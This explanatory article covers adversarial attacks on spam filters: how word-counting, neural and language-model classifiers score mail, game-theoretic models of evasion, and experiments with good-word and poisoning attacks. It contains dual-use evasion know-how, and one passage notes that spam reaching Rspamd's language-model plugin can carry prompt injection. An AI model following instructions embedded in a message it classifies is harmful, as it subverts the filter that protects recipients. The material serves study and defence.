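# Adversarial manipulation of text classifiers and what it means for spam filtering

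## How spam filters classify text, and what it means to attack one

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. The most familiar example is the spam filter, which sorts email into spam and ham. Spam is unwanted mail, including phishing (mail that tries to trick its reader into giving up money or passwords), and ham is legitimate mail. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled. An outsider can deliberately cause a classifier to make some mistakes by making small changes to a text or to the examples it learns from.

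Researchers call the study of such interference adversarial machine learning, and they have mostly worked with images. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) points out that image recognition has hardly any real adversaries, while security software has many, with specific goals. Spam filtering is an old example. The programmer Paul Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, dates the first papers on filtering spam by word statistics to a 1998 conference, and spammers have had a reason to defeat such filters ever since.

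A spam filter is the whole system that decides whether mail reaches the inbox, and its text classifier is one part of that system. A spammer can therefore fool the classifier and still fail to deliver the message.

### One message through a modern filter

Suppose someone sends a million copies of a message that offers a cheap loan and links to an application form. Microsoft describes Defender for Office 365, the filter it sells to organisations, as a stack of four phases, and the message would normally pass through them in order.

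At the edge of the network, the filter checks where the message comes from. It blocks internet addresses and domains with a bad record and slows down any address that sends a lot of mail in a short time. Microsoft concedes that these blocks are now "relatively simple for bad actors to overcome" and stop less traffic than they used to.

The next checks are on the sender's identity and rest on three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature that the receiver can verify. DMARC ties both checks to the address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails. None of these checks involves the wording of the message. They also don't show that anyone wants it, because a spammer who registers a domain and configures it properly will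 pass all three. Microsoft's filter also checks a few characters of text when it compares the sender's name and address with those of the recipient's usual correspondents, and when it looks for addresses in which, say, a Greek letter replaces a Latin one.

The filter examines content only in the third phase, where most of the work concerns attachments and links. Antivirus software scans the attachments, and the filter opens suspicious files and links in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can watch what they do. Google describes similar tools for Gmail: a scanner that processes more than 300 billion attachments a week, reputation and similarity checks on links, and a model that delays fewer than 0.05% of messages to check them further for phishing. Two of the eleven steps that Microsoft lists under content filtering apply machine learning to the words of the message. One set of models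 looks for phishing in the header, body and links, and another identifies suspicious messages by their structure and the frequency of words in the body. Administrators can add their own rules, which may also match on words.

The fourth phase begins after delivery. Microsoft's filter can remove a message from mailboxes once it has recognised it as spam, and it checks links again when somebody clicks on them. Users also report spam that the filter missed and legitimate mail that it wrongly marked as spam. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, calls user feedback "key to this filtering process" and says that the filters learn from what users do. Clea Moore, a product manager at Yahoo Mail, said in Twilio's *Ask the Expert* that user behaviour counts for significantly more than content or subject lines. Yahoo wants bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of the messages that reach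 the inbox, and above 0.3% it may divert their mail to the spam folder or block it. But Moore was advising marketers, who have a lasting reputation to lose. Her ranking may not hold for a criminal who abandons each domain after a day, before many complaints have come in.

A spam filter usually combines the results of its stages to reach a verdict. In SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that dates from 2001, each test that a message matches adds or subtracts points, and the message counts as spam if the total passes a threshold. A single test is seldom enough. Microsoft's *Understanding detection technology in the email entity page* likewise includes a category for verdicts to which several filters contributed, and another for messages that resemble spam the filter has already caught. Rewording the loan message can therefore change the text classifier's contribution and make the message look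 less like earlier spam, but it doesn't change the reputation of the sending domain or the linked site. The effect of rewording depends on the rest of the evidence, and it helps most when the sender has a clean domain and the message has no attachment, because little except the text then counts against the message.

### Three kinds of text classifier

The oldest learned classifiers count words. A naive Bayes classifier, the standard type, records how frequent each word is in known spam and in known ham, and gives a new message the score

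score = ln [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | ham)]

where P(spam) and P(ham) are the shares of spam and ham in the mail as a whole (the priors), P(word | spam) is the probability of the word in spam, and the sum runs over the words of the message. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, and 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns it into a probability.

For the loan message, if spam and ham are equally common, the first term is ln 1, which is zero. If "loan" is 20 times as frequent in spam as in ham, "offer" is 5 times as frequent, and the remaining words are equally frequent in both, the score is ln 20 + ln 5 = 3.00 + 1.61 = 4.61. That means the odds are 100 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of about 99%.

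The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other within each class. In practice, "loan" and "offer" tend to appear together, so counting the full 1.61 for the second word overstates the evidence, and the resulting probabilities are too extreme. The classifier also ignores word order. Each word makes a fixed contribution regardless of the words around it, which is convenient for an attacker. Graham's 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, which made the approach popular, used a variant of this calculation. SpamAssassin still includes a Bayesian component that an administrator trains on local mail.

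In a neural classifier, a word's contribution to the result is no longer fixed and can depend on the surrounding text. "Loan" in a letter from the recipient's own bank can push the result in a different direction from "loan" in a sales pitch. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on a large body of general text, most often a Transformer, which represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a character) as a list of numbers and adjusts that list based on the tokens around it. They then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled spam and ham until its last layer gives a usable probability.

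Gmail's spam classifier is a Transformer too. In a post on its security blog, Google (2023) described giving it a new front end called RETVec, which converts text into numbers character by character and which Google designed to withstand misspellings and odd characters. Google reported that the change raised the detection rate (the share of spam that the classifier catches) by 38% over the baseline and cut false positives (legitimate messages classified as spam) by 19.4%, but it didn't give the baseline figures. If the 38% is a relative gain, the old classifier alone can't have caught more than about 72% of the spam it was measured on, because 1.38 times any higher rate exceeds 100%. That would be compatible with Gmail's claim to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, because that claim covers the whole filter.

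Email providers have since added large language models to these systems. Wen (2024) announced in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new Gmail model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, by itself blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. Chitrakar (2024) reported in *Microsoft Ignite* that Microsoft's purpose-built language models were stopping 140,000 business email compromise messages a day. In this kind of fraud, the sender poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for money, often with no link or attachment for the other stages to examine. Cohen (2025) reported in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* that a model for phishing in general, in service since April 2025, was blocking a million messages a day.

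These are the companies' own figures, and the accuracy claims (99.995% for the first Microsoft model, over 99.99% for the second) are little evidence of how well the models detect fraud. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If one message in 10,000 is a fraud, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The announcements do show that both providers now run language models over mail at scale. Neither company says much about how its model reaches a verdict, so it is hard to tell how closely it resembles the fine-tuned classifiers that researchers attack in the laboratory.

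An administrator can ask a general language model whether a message is spam without first training it on spam. Rspamd (2024), a widely used open-source mail filter, introduced a plugin that sends the model a message's displayed text, its subject, the sender's name as shown and some details of its links, with a prompt asking for a machine-readable probability that the message is spam. The default model in Rspamd's configuration file, *gpt.conf*, is gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the plugin stays off until the administrator supplies a key. Stalwart, an open-source mail server, has a similar feature called *LLM Classifier*, whose default prompt asks the model to label each message unsolicited, commercial, harmful or legitimate. This feature is also off by default, and Stalwart presents it as an addition to a statistical classifier, to be weighed against its cost and delay.

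Rspamd's language model plugin skips any message that the rest of the filter already rates as clearly spam or clearly legitimate, which saves the expense of querying the model. Spam that the other tests rate as clearly legitimate therefore never reaches the model. Spam that does reach it can still use prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the message in the same input, so it may wrongly follow text in the message as an instruction.

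### Why filters let some spam through

A spam message that gets past the filter wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, unless it is a fraud. Losing a job offer or court notice can do much more harm, and the recipient may never learn it was sent. Graham thought this was why nobody had adopted the two filters of 1998. The better one caught 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. At that rate, someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose one about every four days.

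If losing one legitimate message is as bad as letting through *k* spam messages, the filter does least harm when it marks a message as spam only if the odds of spam are above *k* to 1. For naive Bayes, this means a score above ln *k*. With *k* at 99, the threshold is 4.60, and the loan message, at 4.61, narrowly exceeds it and goes to the spam folder. With *k* at 1,000, the threshold is 6.91, so the filter delivers the loan message despite calculating a 99% probability that it is spam.

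Graham built the same caution into his program by counting every occurrence of a word in ham twice, which halves the ratio for each word. "Loan" would drop from 20 to 10 and "offer" from 5 to 2.5, so these two words taken alone would give a spam probability of about 96% instead of 99%. A word equally frequent in spam and ham would count as evidence of ham instead of being neutral. He chose the factor of two by trial and error.

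Large providers show the same preference when something breaks. On 24 January 2026, an overload disrupted Gmail's spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google (2026) reported that Gmail delivered the affected messages with a warning banner, generally within ten minutes, and that no mail was lost. Gmail could have held the mail until the checks were working again. The overload was an accident involving Google's own retry mechanism, not an attack, but the response shows that Google would rather let some spam through than delay legitimate mail. Attackers benefit from this preference every day, because spam can get through without looking like ham, as long as the filter is unsure about it.

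### Attacks and how to measure them

An evasion attack changes a message so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a search for the smallest change *r* to an input *x* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the class the classifier assigns to *x*, and *x* + *r* must still be a valid input. In an image, *r* can be a slight change to the colour of every pixel. Text is made of discrete tokens that can't be shifted slightly, so the attacker has to add, remove, replace or respell them, and search among the combinations.

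The efficiency of the search depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate its gradient, which measures how strongly the result responds to a small change in each input. One method in the survey by Rosenberg and colleagues calculates the direction in which the numbers representing a word would have to move to make the current verdict less likely. It then substitutes the dictionary word closest to that direction and repeats the process until the verdict changes.

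In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the classifier's internals and learns about it by submitting messages and looking at the responses. If the classifier returns a score, the attacker can delete one word at a time, note how far the score drops, and concentrate on the words that matter. (Rosenberg and colleagues call this case grey-box and keep "black-box" for attackers who see only the verdict.) Spammers who write to their own accounts at a large provider usually see only the verdict, inbox or spam folder. That verdict comes from the entire filter, so if the loan message lands in the spam folder, its author can't easily tell whether the wording or the link was responsible.

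A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker builds a substitute classifier, finds a message that fools it, and sends that message to the real target, hoping both make the same mistake. Anyone can install SpamAssassin or Rspamd and read its scores, though a copy trained on different mail will weigh words differently.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the classifier makes errors later. The obvious way to plant them is through the feedback used to keep a filter current. Spammers decide what their spam contains, so they choose some of what the filter learns about spam. Someone who controls many accounts can also report messages under the wrong label.

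Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of texts the classifier got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. *RETVec* (2023), the paper on Gmail's new front end, tested one classifier that was right about 91.8% of unaltered texts and 23.7% of attacked ones, which gives a success rate of (91.8 − 23.7) / 91.8, or 74.2%. A different automated attack on the same classifier left it at 80.9%, a success rate of 11.9%. The rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and shouldn't be read as a property of the classifier alone. The classifier in these tests sorted news items by topic. The measure needs more care when applied to mail, because it can count errors in both directions, and a spammer gains nothing when legitimate mail is marked as spam.

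A spammer also gains nothing from a message that passes the filter but no longer works on its human reader, who has to understand the offer and be able to act on it through a link, a telephone number or a reply. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this need to preserve function perhaps the main difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on security software, since an altered virus must still run. Graham called the message the spammers' "Achilles heel" because they can get round other barriers but have to say what they are selling.

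A spammer can change a message a good deal for the software and hardly at all for the reader, because readers cope with misspellings and clumsy phrasing and never see text that the sender has hidden from them. The spammer's aim is to get more responses, and the number of responses is the number of messages sent, times the share delivered, times the share of readers who respond. If a rewrite triples the share delivered and halves the response rate, the spammer still gets 50% more responses. If it triples the share delivered but only one reader in ten can follow the text, the spammer gets fewer responses than before, even though a laboratory test that counts only the classifier's errors would record a success.

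## Theory of the contest between spammer and filter

The theory of evasion starts with a spammer who has a message to send and a filter that would stop it. Each change to the message has a price, and the spammer wants the cheapest altered message that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, write the price as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the message the spammer would send if there were no filter, x is the altered version, xᵢ records whether (or how often) word i appears in it, and aᵢ is the price of changing that word by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all the messages that the filter accepts. If every aᵢ is 1, the price is simply the number of words changed.

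### The cheapest way through

The loan message of the previous section scored 4.61, with 3.00 from "loan" and 1.61 from "offer". Suppose the filter accepts anything that scores 0 or below. If the spammer misspells "loan" in a way the filter has never seen, the word contributes nothing and the score drops to 1.61. Adding "meeting", which is six times as frequent in ham as in spam, subtracts ln 6, or 1.79, and brings the score to −0.18, so the filter accepts the message. A single change would be enough only if the spammer knew a word a hundred times as frequent in ham as in spam.

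A spammer who won't change the sales pitch can still add words. Adding "meeting" and two words that are each five times as frequent in ham as in spam takes three changes and lowers the score to 4.61 − 1.79 − 1.61 − 1.61 = −0.40.

The best attack depends on the penalty assigned to each change. Misspelling both "loan" and "offer" also takes two changes and scores exactly 0, which passes, but the reader now has two words to decipher. If misspelling "loan" carries a penalty of 3 because some readers will miss the point, and each added word carries a penalty of 1, then misspelling "loan" and adding "meeting" totals 4, while the three added words total only 3. A filter is also easier to evade when its threshold is set higher to protect ham. With the threshold of 4.60 from the previous section, adding a single word 2% more frequent in ham would get the original message through.

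Adding up a separate penalty for each change is a crude way to estimate what a spammer loses by altering a message. Two misspellings can make a sentence unreadable even if each alone is harmless, and twenty extra words may do no harm if they appear below the signature. The formula also omits the effort of finding the right changes and the parts of the filter that don't look at wording.

### A filter that expects to be attacked

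*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the problem as a game in which both the spammer and the filter make moves. The spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and pays for each change, so disguising a message is worthwhile only if the cheapest disguise costs less than the message earns. In the main experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 and each changed word cost 1.

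To disguise spam from a naive Bayes filter with the least alteration, a spammer must choose from a list of changes, each with a size and an effect on the score. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. This difficulty gives the filter little protection, because rounding the scores to whole steps makes an efficient solution possible. Dalvi and colleagues used this rounding to disguise a message in under 5 milliseconds when they measured changes by word and in about half a second when they measured them by character.

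The filter then replies to this strategy. An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how often spam looks like the message x′ in front of it. The adversary-aware version estimates how often spam would look like x′ once the spammer had finished with it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′.

Few spam messages naturally contain both "meeting" and a misspelled "loan". But the original loan message is common, and the filter can calculate that the spammer would change it into this disguised version. The filter therefore adds the probability of the original message to that of the disguised one.

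This calculation requires the spammer's prices and earnings, and the model assumes that the filter has them. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training mail, and that the spammer knows the naive Bayes model completely but believes the filter still uses it unmodified, which puts the filter exactly one move ahead.

Under those assumptions, the gain is large. On Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before any attack. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, naive Bayes missed all 481 and the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. False positives fell from two to none in the word-adding test.

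These numbers are not a forecast for live mail, though, because the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy assumed in the filter's design.

Taken literally, the formula assigns the unaltered loan message zero probability of being spam, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. The filter would therefore deliver the message if a lazy spammer sent it unaltered.

### Learning the filter's weak points by testing it

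Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, so they let the spammer query it instead. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, knows which features the filter uses, and can submit any message to see whether it is blocked. They named this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

A class of filters is "ACRE learnable" if some procedure always finds a lowest-cost accepted message using a number of queries that is at most polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two starting messages. For example, if the number of queries grows with the square of the vocabulary size, doubling the vocabulary quadruples the queries, whereas under exponential growth each additional word could double them. A class is "ACRE k-learnable" if some procedure,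 under the same limit on queries, always finds an accepted message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The spammer needs to find only one low-cost message that the filter accepts and doesn't have to learn how the filter treats most mail.

Lowd and Meek proved two results for linear filters, which add up a weighted contribution from each feature, as naive Bayes does. The first covers continuous features, which can take any value. The spammer changes the blocked message into the accepted one, feature by feature, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must carry some weight, so the spammer adjusts it in smaller and smaller steps to reach a message right at the threshold. The spammer then moves each other feature in turn to see how far it has to go before the verdict changes; the shorter the distance, the larger the weight. Each change to the blocked message carries a penalty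 for the spammer, and the attack with the smallest total penalty changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty. The procedure finds an attack whose penalty is within a factor of 1 + ε of that minimum, for any ε the spammer chooses.

Applied to words, this result can require an impossible change. If all changes are equally difficult, "loan" has the most weight per unit in the example, and the easiest attack is to lower its count by 4.61 / 3.00, or 1.54. But the message contains "loan" only once, so the count would have to fall to −0.54.

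Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present, rule out such messages but make it harder to work out how the filter treats each word. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, because the word may matter only in messages extremely close to the threshold. The spammer doesn't need to know this, and can instead start with the accepted message and list all its differences from the spam they want to send. They undo any difference that isn't needed to get past the filter, then try to replace any two with a single new one, and stop when neither step works.

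Suppose the spammer has reached the version of the loan message with three added words. Undoing any one of them gets the message blocked. But replacing the two weaker words with a misspelled "loan" gives a score of −0.18, so the message passes with two changes instead of three. In general, if some accepted message needed fewer than half as many changes as the current one, its most effective change would outweigh the two least effective current changes combined, and the procedure would find that swap. If all changes count equally, the result therefore needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

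Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of the attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against naive Bayes, a spammer with a list of 23,000 English words needed a median of 23 changes and 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 34 changes and 25,000 queries. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade, with medians of 10 changes and 119,000 queries using the long list. No successful attack needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the runs that never found a first word to work with, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Both filters also marked 10% of legitimate mail as spam, which is far more than a provider could accept, and a more lenient threshold would have made the attacks easier.

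Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that a spammer can evade a filter without first estimating its weights, and that the filter needn't be linear. The method works if either the blocked messages or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. One example is a filter that accepts whatever lies within a certain distance of normal mail.

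If the set of blocked messages is convex, the spammer can search for the smallest change that gets a message past the filter. The spammer picks an amount of change C and tests every message that differs from the original by C in a single feature, up or down. With D features, that is 2D messages. If the filter blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every message with a total change of C or less. If it accepts one, the spammer has a message that gets through with a change of C. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimum, and the spammer repeats the test with a new C inside that range. Getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum takes at most 2D × L queries, where L is the number of rounds. With 23,000 features, an initial hundredfold range and a tolerance of 10%, L is 6 and the limit is 276,000 queries. In a refined version, the number of queries grows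 as D × √L instead of D × L.

Nelson and colleagues proved that no procedure can guarantee such a result in fewer than D queries, here 23,000. The number of queries needed also depends on how the change to a message is measured. If it is measured as the straight-line distance between messages instead of the sum of the changes, a convex blocked set can require exponentially many queries.

### When the filter has to move first

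A provider usually has to deploy a filter before seeing how spammers respond. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The provider leads by fixing the filter's weights w, and the senders follow by changing their mail to minimise their own costs. The provider chooses w so that the filter performs as well as possible after that response.

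The older worst-case approach assumes that the sender wants to harm the filter as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which isn't the exact opposite of what a provider wants. In their setting, a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, assumes that both sides move at once. That assumption fails when a spammer can test the filter.

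Optimising one side's choice while accounting for the other's best response is NP-hard even in simple cases. Brückner and Scheffer made the problem manageable by letting messages move freely in feature space and penalising the square of the distance moved. Each message then moves in a straight line along w, the direction that changes its score fastest. In one version, where senders want only low scores, the solution is a known kind of classifier that leaves a wider safety margin on the spam side than on the ham side. This margin allows for spam drifting towards ham, and it widens as the penalty for changing a message falls.

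They trained such filters on 400 messages at a time from the oldest part of four mail collections and tested them on the later mail. The longest collection covered 1999 to 2006. Their best version was significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It won 16 comparisons and lost 14 against a filter based on the Nash equilibrium, so the order of moves made little measurable difference. The advantage over ordinary classifiers shrank as the training set grew.

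This test is more realistic than the one by Dalvi and colleagues, since real spammers wrote the later messages. But they wrote them with other filters in mind and had no chance to respond to these. The game-based filters handled mail that had changed over time better, but the results don't show how the filters would perform against someone trying to defeat them.

Later work has concentrated on making the game easier to solve. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) covers a version where both sides have squared-error costs, and still assumes the spammer has full knowledge of the filter. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) describes how earlier methods are limited in practice when there are many features. This is normal when the features are words, and the four collections above had between about 215,000 and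 582,000 features each. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) places these games within a broader theory of models that change the data they are later applied to.

### Neural networks, noise and retraining

A spammer facing a neural classifier still wants to find the accepted message closest to the one they would like to send, but most of the guarantees about finding it no longer hold. Words no longer have fixed weights to discover, and the blocked messages may not form a convex set. For example, a filter might block every message with one change but accept one that combines two of those changes, and the test by Nelson and colleagues would then wrongly rule out an attack close to the original message. This hurts the defender more than the spammer, because the spammer needs only one message that works, while the defender would like proof that no message close to the original will get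 through.

Attackers can still use the linear theory as an approximation. DeepFool, an attack that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, treats the network as linear near the current input, calculates the shortest step to the boundary, takes it and repeats. Another attack, ZOO, needs only the network's scores. It estimates each feature's effect by raising and lowering the feature slightly and comparing the two results. Neither attack has a guarantee like the factor of two for Boolean features, and text can't be changed by such small amounts.

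Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from any given family, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn a copy. The attacker can use the same learning method and has an easier task, because some classifier in the family fits the verdicts perfectly. It is less clear whether this result covers neural networks, since training them works well in practice but there is no general proof that it must. The copy is also accurate only on average, for the kind of mail the attacker observed. It may agree with the original on nearly all ordinary messages and still be wrong about the strange, altered ones that an attacker wants to send.

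A filter is harder for spammers to copy if its verdicts are partly random. If a filter switches at random between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of mail, and uses one of them with probability p, the best copy errs on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p). For example, if the classifiers disagree on 4% of mail and each is used half the time, the best copy errs on 2%. Two good classifiers seldom disagree, however, so the protection is greatest when at least one of them is poor. In tests on the Enron email collection, Vorobeychik and Li found that the benefit faded as the defender's training set grew. Their analysis favours an even split against highly targeted attacks, but typically favours using only the better classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which include most spam.

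Noise also disrupts the query procedures, because a single wrong verdict can send the search in the wrong direction. If errors are independent, the attacker can reduce them by repeating each query and taking the majority verdict. When one verdict in ten is wrong, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the attack needs five times as many queries. Verdicts from a working filter aren't independent, however, because each test message can damage the sender's reputation or train the filter to recognise the next one, so the verdict on the fifth copy may depend on the first four.

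Limits on queries are therefore a more serious obstacle than the polynomial bounds suggest. At one message a second, 261,000 queries take three days and 25,000 take seven hours, and a provider may well notice either. But the bounds are for a spammer who wants to get past any filter of the given type with close to the fewest added words possible. A spammer who accepts twice as many added words, or who can guess which words are typical of business mail, may need far fewer queries.

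Retraining undermines the assumption that the filter stays the same during the attack. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter would still be useful later. Dalvi and colleagues had already simulated a repeated game in which the spammer added words and the filter relearned after each round. The game never settled. Words that marked a message as ham lost their value to the spammer as they became common in spam. The spammer then stopped using them, which made them valuable again.

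The loan message would go through the same cycle. If enough spam contains "meeting" to make the word equally frequent in both classes, the disguised message's score goes back up from −0.18 to 1.61 and the filter blocks it. Hardly any legitimate mail contains the misspelled "loan", so after retraining it could count more heavily against the message than the correct spelling did. The spammer then has to find new changes, but the filter must first collect and learn from enough labelled messages with the old ones, and a short campaign may be over by then.

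## Experiments on evading filters that count words

Spammers were attacking word-counting filters before anyone had measured how well the attacks worked. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers could get past a Bayesian filter only by adding good tokens or using fewer bad ones, and that they were trying both. His own filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam.

Most of the early experiments tested the good-word attack, in which the spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't find out which words to add, because the words that best indicate legitimate mail, such as friends' names and job jargon, differ for each recipient. Software companies disagreed about whether the attack worked, and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that each company's opinion favored its own product. Postini and Cloudmark,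 whose filters weren't Bayesian, claimed that added words fooled Bayesian filters, while Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian, claimed that they had little effect.

### Random words and common words

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the early Bayesian filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message. POPFile delivered only one in 2,500 of the altered messages.

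The second attack used feedback from delivered messages. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Each copy also contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when it loads. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second, "evil" filter on its words, which gave him a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile. He considered the attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to beat one person's filter. Blocking remote images also removes the feedback, and Atwood noted in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that Microsoft had begun blocking them by default in its Outlook Express mail program.

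In the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* (2004), Graham-Cumming also reported trying an easier method, which weakens Graham's argument. He looked up uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public web pages, and about 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. This worked less well than the 10,000 messages, but it needs no queries, and spammers already visit such pages to collect addresses.

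The same year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared random dictionary words with common English words. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, which both filters recognised as spam, and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also return the verdict "unsure", did much worse:

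| Words added | Random words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later summarised this by saying that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes. That is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past, because SpamBayes classified none of those messages as ham. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little. It then accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words added, down from 943.

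Adding common words pushed CRM114's scores further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggested that the added words had formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. Adding a good word may do little for a spammer if the filter also looks at the words around it. The experiment can't establish how many words a spammer typically needs, though, because every test message was a version of the same advertisement. The messages also had very few headers, which most Bayesian filters rely heavily on.

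Similar filters can have different weaknesses. SpamBayes counts a word only once per message, whereas POPFile counts every repetition. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could exploit POPFile's counting of repetitions. If the filter in the loan example counted repetitions, three uses of "meeting", each worth −1.79, would outweigh the message's score of 4.61.

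### How many good words it takes

The most thorough of these studies is Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). As in their theoretical work, they attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled before May 2004. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that month. Both filters are linear, but naive Bayes calculates each weight separately from word frequencies, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to best predict the labels.

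Because each word adds a fixed amount to a message's score, one list of good words can disguise millions of different messages. The minimum-cost attacks of the previous section instead look for the best change to a single message. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

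The first attacks used words chosen without any feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Adding words that were merely common in ordinary English helped, but the spammer usually needed more than 1,000 of them. Ranking words by how common they were in ordinary English relative to spam worked much better, and anyone could do this with public text collections.

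A spammer who can query the filter can test words directly. The spammer first changes a message word by word, as in Lowd and Meek's theoretical attack, until the filter only just blocks it. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one at a time and keeps those that get it accepted. To find the strongest words, the spammer also adds a known bad word and checks which good words outweigh it.

The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

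| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent words on Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency relative to spam, Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Frequency relative to spam, written English | 133 | 305 |
| Frequency relative to spam, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequency relative to spam, Usenet | 257 | 149 |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
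| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Lowd and Meek concluded that half of the blocked spam would get past either filter with at most 150 added words if the spammer had no feedback, and with 30 if the spammer could send queries. The table supports both claims, but the 150 figure assumes the spammer uses the best word list for each filter, and a spammer without feedback can't know which list that is. With the most reliable single list, from spoken English, the spammer needs 256 words to get the same result against both filters. The figures for attacks without queries are also estimates from typical word weights, not counts of delivered messages.

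Lowd and Meek again set the false positive rate at 10%, although some of that apparent error came from users' mistaken labels. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade, as the theory predicts.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before the attack but was easier to evade with queries. Its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a few well-chosen words could provide most of the score reduction a spammer needed. Training that favored smaller weights forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained easier to evade than naive Bayes.

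The more people share a filter, the more queries are worth sending to it. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for a list that would get ten million messages through, but considered even 10,000 possibly too many for a filter protecting 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming's 10,000 messages gave access to only one inbox. If a million people had shared POPFile with the same training data, the same effort might have been worthwhile.

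### Retraining against good words

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. They took 5,000 of the test messages and disguised the spam among them by adding good words one at a time, stopping when a message passed the filter or when they had added 100 words. They then added these messages to the training data with extra weight and tested the filters on the other 5,000.

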